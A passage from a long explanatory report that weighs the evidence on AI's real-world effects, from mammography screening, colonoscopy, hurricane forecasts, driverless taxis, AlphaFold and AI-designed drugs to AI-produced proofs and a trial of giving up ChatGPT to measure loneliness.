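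The possible benefit is also small in absolute terms. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one fewer for nearly 5,000 women screened, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer per 1,000. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

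The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was statistically significant. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the standard group. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

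Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to start with, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up. Some of that difference may be chance. Many of the extra cases are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening round, so those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused trouble. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman because she has treatment she didn't need.

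Hernström and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the extra cancers reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers raise the most concern about overdiagnosis, but about half of the extra ones were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous. These findings make it unlikely that overdiagnosis explains the whole increase, but they don't show how much of it there was. Later screening rounds would help, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

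MASAI measured cancer diagnoses and radiologists' workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, notes that none of the trial's three reports assessed deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI saved lives, but it gives strong evidence that a health service can get at least comparable screening with far less of its radiologists' time. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce, although nobody measured how they used the time they saved.

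The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun using the method, according to Lund University. England is running a larger test, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. Recruitment had begun by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

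AI may prove more useful for deciding who needs a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which software identified women who had a normal mammogram but a high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI scan. Much of that benefit comes from the MRI scan itself, but a screening programme can't scan everyone, so it needs a way to choose.

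### When the expert doesn't catch the mistake

Radiologists can miss errors made by specialised AI, although its supporters often assume that professionals will notice them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. They typically caught 71% of them when working alone and 39% with the AI's prompts.

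Both studies exaggerate the danger in everyday use. In the first, the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than a real screening system would have, and the second deliberately included many AI errors. MASAI measured radiologists and software working together, so its results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI. But the two experiments show that expert review isn't enough to make an unreliable system safe.

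The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before independent researchers evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing how often it was wrong.

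US health organisations used another system to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted future medical spending accurately, but spending was a poor stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system missed many Black patients who needed help. When researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

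Even the better medical trials often don't show whether patients' health improved. One trial that Sánchez reviews used AI to detect blocked arteries in brain scans and alert the stroke team. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner, which probably helps because brain tissue dies quickly during a stroke. The trial was large enough to measure the time saved but was not designed to show whether more patients recovered.

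### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Using AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors measure the quality of colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. According to a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raises this rate by about 8 percentage points.

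*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

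Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

However, the researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with fewer detections, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3%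 of patients, also below the 28.4% before AI arrived. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The number of advanced adenomas, which carry the greatest cancer risk, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did become less attentive, they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

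A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
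|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors gained little from the software and lost little when they no longer had it. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, but that remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

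The Norwegian trial is more reassuring than the Polish study because its three phases were planned in advance and it lasted years instead of months. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and other changes over time could have hidden one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have become worse at finding small growths in particular. A journal editorial about a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

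On present evidence, loss of skill is a plausible risk of unknown size. It matters more if doctors often work without the software. If a hospital always has the software running, patients are affected only by how well doctors perform with it.

The evidence on benefits is also less complete than for breast screening. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel-cancer prevention, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and doctors using it also remove 11–39% more polyps that would never have become cancer. Finding adenomas does prevent cancer in general, so some benefit is likely, but no trial has measured effects beyond the growths themselves.

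### Better weather forecasts

Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. AI models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is now among the center's best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives an extra day of warning. Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Through September 6 of the 2026 season, it predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and their strength about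 as well.

The official forecasters could see AI models' predictions, so the comparison is between the model and people who had AI's help. It ends before the usual peak of the Atlantic season, though, and a few unusual storms could change the figures.

These numbers measure forecast accuracy, which is the first step towards protecting people. An extra day of warning helps if officials use it to evacuate the right places and residents leave. It could also spare people outside the storm's path an unnecessary evacuation. Neither AFP's figures nor Lowry's show how often any of this happened.

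Ordinary weather forecasts provide some evidence that accuracy saves lives. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), the economists Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared US temperature forecasts with death records over twelve years. More people died when the weather turned out more extreme than forecast, presumably because they hadn't prepared. Errors in the other direction didn't offset these deaths, so smaller errors should mean fewer deaths. The economists estimated that forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. They studied past forecasts, not AI, but the mechanism should be the same however a forecast is made.

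The best test of whether forecasts change decisions comes from Indian farming. Many farmers there depend on the summer monsoon and must decide what and how much to plant before they know when it will arrive. Seedlings sown too early can die in a dry spell, and farmers who expect a long season but get a short one may lose what they spent on seed and fertiliser.

In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues describe their randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Farmers in some villages received a forecast of when the rains would start, well before they had to plant, and were compared with farmers in villages without it. Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked farmers when they expected the rains, so they could tell whether it was good or bad news for each one.

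Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted substantially less land and spent less on some supplies, while those who got good news spent more. Averaging the two groups would have hidden much of the effect, because they responded in opposite ways. The size of the harvest is also a poor measure of the forecast's value, because a farmer who plants less before a bad season grows less food but may be better off, having kept the money for something else.

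The trial shows that farmers will act on a forecast they trust, but it provides much stronger evidence about their decisions than about how well their families lived afterwards. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast without using any of the new AI weather models. AI contributes by making good forecasts of this kind cheaper and more widely available.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere helped to develop the forecasts, which used AI models from Google and the European weather centre, ECMWF. The monsoon started early that year and then stalled for weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

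The case that this helped farmers rests on two pieces of evidence, an accurate AI forecast in 2025 and an earlier trial in which farmers responded to a different forecast. Combining them is reasonable, but a smaller share of farmers may respond to a brief text message than to the forecasts in the trial. Even a small benefit per farmer would be large in total across 38 million farmers, and each message costs very little.

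### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis affect people the most directly of these systems, because nobody has to decide whether to follow the software's advice. If the software drives badly, people get hurt, and researchers can count the injuries.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all of Waymo's driving without anyone behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that US law requires companies to file. The human benchmark uses crash and mileage records from the places where Waymo operates, adjusted to match Waymo's types of road and vehicle.

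Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury than the benchmark, 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied. In an earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's overall rate was 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers.

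Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, which had an interest in the result. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, but the choice of benchmark requires judgment. For example, human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. A 2024 study involving the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. The cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected. Waymo staff took part in this study too, but insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, and claims depend less on what a company chooses to count as a crash.

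A poorly chosen benchmark could not easily explain a difference this large. Even if the true human rate were 1.4 injury crashes per million miles, half the earlier paper's estimate, Waymo's rate of 0.6 would still be less than half the human rate.

Comparing death rates reliably would take far more driving than the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study. About 1.26 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would on average cause less than one death over that distance. The data also come almost entirely from city streets, because Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025. Its fleet has grown a great deal since the study ended.

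Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that injures no one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, when children might have been crossing. Every car had the same fault, but the company could correct it in all of them at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Cruise's cars were also specialised systems for driving, but California suspended the company's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of them hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Another vehicle had knocked her into the car's path.

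Injuries per mile are a more direct measure of human well-being than anything in the hurricane or colonoscopy studies. The effect of driverless taxis on a city's road safety also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. Replacing a drunk driver with a driverless taxi prevents more harm than average, but replacing a bus trip may prevent none, because buses are already very safe.

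## AI in scientific research: from AlphaFold to general models

A driverless taxi can help or harm its passengers within minutes, but AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes can improve health only indirectly. A prediction has to help a biologist understand a disease, a company has to turn that understanding into a drug, and the drug has to work in people. AlphaFold is the usual example of AI that does good, and Hassabis wishes AI companies had built more tools like it, so it matters how far its effects have progressed through these steps.

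### What AlphaFold2 predicts

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs attach to a protein and block or change its activity, so a chemist who knows the protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits.

Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from an organism's DNA, but finding the protein's three-dimensional structure is slow and expensive. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months or years of experiments and cost $100,000 or more. After about fifty years of work, biologists had structures for fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

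AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of the program, predicts a protein's shape by comparing its sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Statistical patterns across these sequences suggest which amino acids end up close together. Every two years, research teams compete to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. In 2020 AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, a score the judges had long treated as equivalent to an experimental result.

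In July 2021 Google DeepMind freely released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted protein structures. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Few biologists had expected such accuracy so soon, and they all got access on the same day, which makes the release a good natural experiment. The amount biologists learned also varied greatly by protein. A prediction added little if a laboratory had already solved the protein's structure, but otherwise it gave biologists a good estimate of a structure they had lacked.

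### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein compared these two groups using a database in which expert curators link each paper to the proteins it covers. Their sample had 546,646 proteins, and about 8% of the proteins in the database had a structure from experiments before the release. They counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that reported a structure, to see whether AlphaFold had changed other kinds of research.

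Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each to begin with, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. Suppose papers on solved proteins rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a year, an increase of 10%, and papers on unsolved proteins rise from 500 to 660, an increase of 32%. Research on unsolved proteins has then grown by 20% relative to research on solved ones, because 1.32 divided by 1.10 is 1.2. Treating that 20% as AlphaFold's effect assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, as they roughly had before the release.

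Research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% after the release, relative to research on proteins already solved, and by 35–40% by 2024. The effect shrinks to 7–17% if a protein also counts as solved when a fairly similar one had a known structure. In papers about disease, the increase began later, around 2023, but reached at least 60% by 2024.

AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli study fertilisation. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

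The percentages are relative, so if a biologist drops a solved protein to study an unsolved one, the measure goes up even though the total amount of research stays the same. Only about 2% of protein papers cited AlphaFold in 2024, though many biologists probably use it without citing it. Papers on previously unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests that it caused at least some of the shift. But with so few citations, it's hard to rule out other causes.

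AlphaFold has not so far replaced expensive experiments. Laboratories published new experimental structures at almost the same rate after July 2021 as before, and they weren't just finishing old projects. Some researchers may prefer the work they trained for, but there are also scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. In a comparison of around 100 structures, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a drug attached.

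Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to help determine protein structures by experiment. The most common experimental method, X-ray crystallography, produces a pattern that is much easier to interpret if you start from a similar structure. When biologists do this for proteins with no close relative among the known structures, they now start from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

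Drug research hasn't shifted in the same way. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drug molecules attach to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. In the three years after the release, they found no significant increase in tests on previously unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. This is weak evidence that AlphaFold had no effect, because the estimates are imprecise and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. But it fits Hill and Stein's suggestion that knowing a protein's structure isn't enough. A company also wants to know what the protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease, which the new basic research may eventually show.

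### Why other studies find more

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), of the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, report larger effects in *AI in Science*. They traced AlphaFold's influence through citations. Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, such as a report of a drug trial. Papers and researchers that built on it were 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent, and the researchers also submitted 45–49% more experimental structures.

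Google DeepMind (2025) repeats the finding of doubled clinical citations in its account of AlphaFold's first five years. That finding applies to papers, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such increase for the researchers who used AlphaFold. Perhaps these researchers used it on the projects that were already closest to medicine, whose papers would have attracted clinical citations anyway. Other recent advances in structural biology were associated with a similar increase in patent citations. Google DeepMind supported Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods. Richardson's later article, *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (2026), describes the effect on applied research as "moderate and mixed".

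Comparing scientists who use AlphaFold with those who don't raises the same problem as comparing chatbot users with non-users. Ambitious, well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools first, and they would have produced more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this bias, but acknowledge that they can't eliminate it. Hill and Stein avoid much of it by comparing proteins instead of people.

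The two sets of results on experimental structures conflict less than they seem to. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold. Even if AlphaFold had raised those scientists' output by 45%, the field's total would be only about 7% higher than without it. An increase that small would be hard to see in the counts Hill and Stein used.

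Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. The comparison includes all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold, so it avoids the bias towards keen adopters but dilutes any effect on users. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations and they published 4% more in high-impact journals.

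Scientists who were already highly cited were twice as likely as their less-cited colleagues to use AlphaFold successfully, and the citation gap between the two groups widened. AlphaFold is free, but using it well seems to take skills or resources that leading scientists are more likely to have.

Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold draws biologists towards unfamiliar proteins. The answer matters to patients because drugs could probably act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them. A treatment for a neglected disease may depend on a protein that hardly anyone has studied.

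Sun and colleagues are optimistic. They found that the share of new experimental structures that were of novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold. The fall stopped after its release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, are less optimistic. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it predicts badly. For a protein with full coverage, experimental structures rose by 41%, but the extra work went into proteins that biologists had already studied. The number of proteins given a first experimental structure didn't rise, and those proteins were increasingly close relatives of known ones.

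Part of this disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared the change with a forecast of the old trend, so the end of a decline would count as a gain even if output did not rise. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so their 41% could include work that laboratories moved between the two groups, with little change in the total. The two teams also define a new protein differently. But Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures with novel shapes, which is hard to reconcile with research expanding into new areas, so the question remains open.

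### From a protein structure to a medicine

A new protein structure can lead to a medicine quickly if scientists already know what the protein does. In the 1980s, researchers found that HIV couldn't produce infectious copies of itself without an enzyme called protease. Laboratories first reported the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block it, and US regulators approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

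Hill and Stein stress that this was highly unusual. The AIDS epidemic led regulators to speed up their reviews. A drug typically takes 10–15 years to develop, so the first medicine to begin with a structure AlphaFold released in 2021 would arrive between 2031 and 2036. Its absence in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about whether AlphaFold will eventually improve people's health.

Laboratory and animal tests come first. A company then has to show that the drug is safe and works in people, usually in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the following figures, which it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

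| Phase | People | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25–30% |

Multiplying the success rates of the three phases shows that about 6% or 7% of drugs that enter trials get through all of them, a little below the 10% that Hassabis quoted. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

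Bilodeau reports that the few AI-discovered drugs to reach trials have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last. This may be because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, and AI can help chemists design a better molecule, while phase 2 begins to test whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients. A well-designed molecule can't make up for the wrong choice of protein. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90% and changed nothing else, 7 to 9 drugs in 100 would get through trials instead of 6 or 7. One AI-identified candidate, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial.

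### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is probably the best test so far of what AI can add to drug development, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, whose doctors worked on the drug's trial, reports that about 5 million people have the disease and survive an average of 3–4 years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow it but can't stop it. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for further development, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

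*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a small phase 2 trial. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. According to BiopharmaTrend, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among those on the placebo.

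That result is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally only declines. But the trial was mainly meant to test safety, and each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

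Patients in the trial also reported on their quality of life, which few studies of specialised AI measure. Those results were "largely inconclusive", according to the medical news site AJMC, although patients on the highest dose said their coughing had improved. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which should provide much better evidence.

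Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. In two large phase 3 trials, it worked better than both a placebo and apremilast, an existing pill, according to Dermatology Times' *Phase 3 Results Signal a New Era for Oral Targeted Therapy* (2026). The newest result, from June 2026, is from a direct comparison by its owner, Takeda, with a rival pill, Sotyktu. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that after 16 weeks more than a third of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over twice the share on Sotyktu. Takeda had not yet published detailed data.

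Patients can see and feel clear skin, so this is the nearest thing to a direct gain in well-being from an AI-designed drug. It is less clear how much AI contributed. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and according to AIAIAI.FYI, people disagree about whether to call the result an AI drug. Sotyktu acts on the same protein, so AI didn't lead to a new way to treat psoriasis. It may have helped chemists find a better molecule, but nobody knows what they would have found without it.

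No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The agency should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027.

### General models start designing proteins

Richardson suggests that AlphaFold hasn't had a larger effect on medicine partly because it helps with only a small part of drug research. He thinks more flexible tools that can do several related tasks may be necessary. General models are an obvious candidate, and scientists already use them for everyday work. Mohnen and Gans, for example, thank ChatGPT and two Claude models for research assistance with their study of AlphaFold.

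In November 2026, OpenAI used its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design new proteins, as it describes in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In the first experiment, the company aimed to make small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed shapes to fit them. In one case, it proposed ways the target and the new protein might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences for the designs and helped select which to test.

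A laboratory tested 322 designs that GPT-6.2 had produced with help from specialised models. Of these, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they give only a rough idea of which system is better. The 10.9% figure also doesn't separate GPT-6.2's contribution from that of the specialised models.

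In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. About two-thirds of the altered antibody pieces and 70% of the redesigned nanobodies attached to their targets. These rates are much higher, but the task is probably easier because the original proteins already worked. On a computer-scored test of protein design, OpenAI's latest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. No laboratory test has yet confirmed the internal model's result.

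These experiments make the distinction between specialised and general AI less clear. A general model did work that normally requires a specialised one, but it needed specialised models to finish the task and a laboratory to check the results.

Nothing has changed for patients yet. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory is at about the stage of development where Hill and Stein looked for an effect of AlphaFold and found none. The protein may attach too weakly to be useful, break down in the body or cause side effects, and it would still have to pass animal tests and all three phases of human trials.

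### Proofs by AI

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) observed that AI had made slower progress in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work. A computer can check a proof without waiting for cells to grow. In 2026, AI solved several famous mathematical problems.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a US foundation had offered $1 million each. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

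Engineers and forecasters already use approximate versions of these equations for aircraft and the weather. The proof concerns an extreme case that doesn't occur in real air or water, so it won't by itself make a flight safer or a forecast more accurate. For now, it helps people understand the equations better, and its methods may be useful elsewhere.

Another result shows even more clearly how an important discovery can have almost no practical effect. The standard methods for checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero take roughly n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, although many computer scientists had believed that no method could do substantially better than n². According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced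 the original proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

This refutes an assumption that theorists had used to derive many other results. But on a list of a billion numbers, going from n² to n<sup>1.9992</sup> saves less than 2% of the steps, and the new method is more complicated, which could easily cancel out that saving. If later researchers lower the exponent further, the discovery could start to matter outside theory.

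Linear programming, which is closer to everyday life, finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest staff rota that covers every shift. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes an AI solution that OpenAI released that month to one of the field's biggest open problems. The solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

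Existing software already solves most practical problems of this kind quickly, and a better theoretical guarantee doesn't necessarily make a program faster. But if the new algorithm or a later version of it is faster, people could benefit much sooner than they would from a new drug. A software company could test it on real schedules and include it in its next update, without ten years of trials.

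## Experiments that give people a chatbot or take it away

Researchers can measure how a general assistant affects people much sooner than they can measure the effects of a new drug. They can pay users to stop using a chatbot, or ask people to start, and measure how those people feel a few weeks later. Most of these experiments focus on loneliness. Some technology executives promote chatbots as a remedy for it, while critics suspect that chatbots make it worse.

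### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which ran from May to July 2026, is the best evidence on people who already use an assistant for everyday tasks. The researchers screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and ended up with 625 who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of these users to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to stop for one day.

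In the experiment reported in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), participants had to give up other assistants as well as ChatGPT. They installed a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses, so they couldn't switch to Claude or Gemini in the browser. The extension also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including any held on a phone. If someone used another company's phone app, the researchers would know only if the person admitted it.

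The control group went one day without the chatbot to make the two groups' experiences a little more alike. People who give up nothing can easily tell that they are the comparison group, and they may lose interest or guess which answers the researchers hope for.

Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can affect people's social lives even when they mostly ask it for practical help.

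The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group:

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
| Number of social interactions, from daily surveys | +0.15 SD | Yes |
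| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 SD | No |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 SD | No |

The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the gaps between the groups in socialising time and number of interactions both widened significantly over the two weeks. You would expect this if people needed a few days to find other ways of getting help or filling their time.

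Participants became slightly less lonely, but their mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. Loneliness is only one influence on mood, so a change of 0.10 SD in loneliness might alter mood by only a few hundredths of an SD, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

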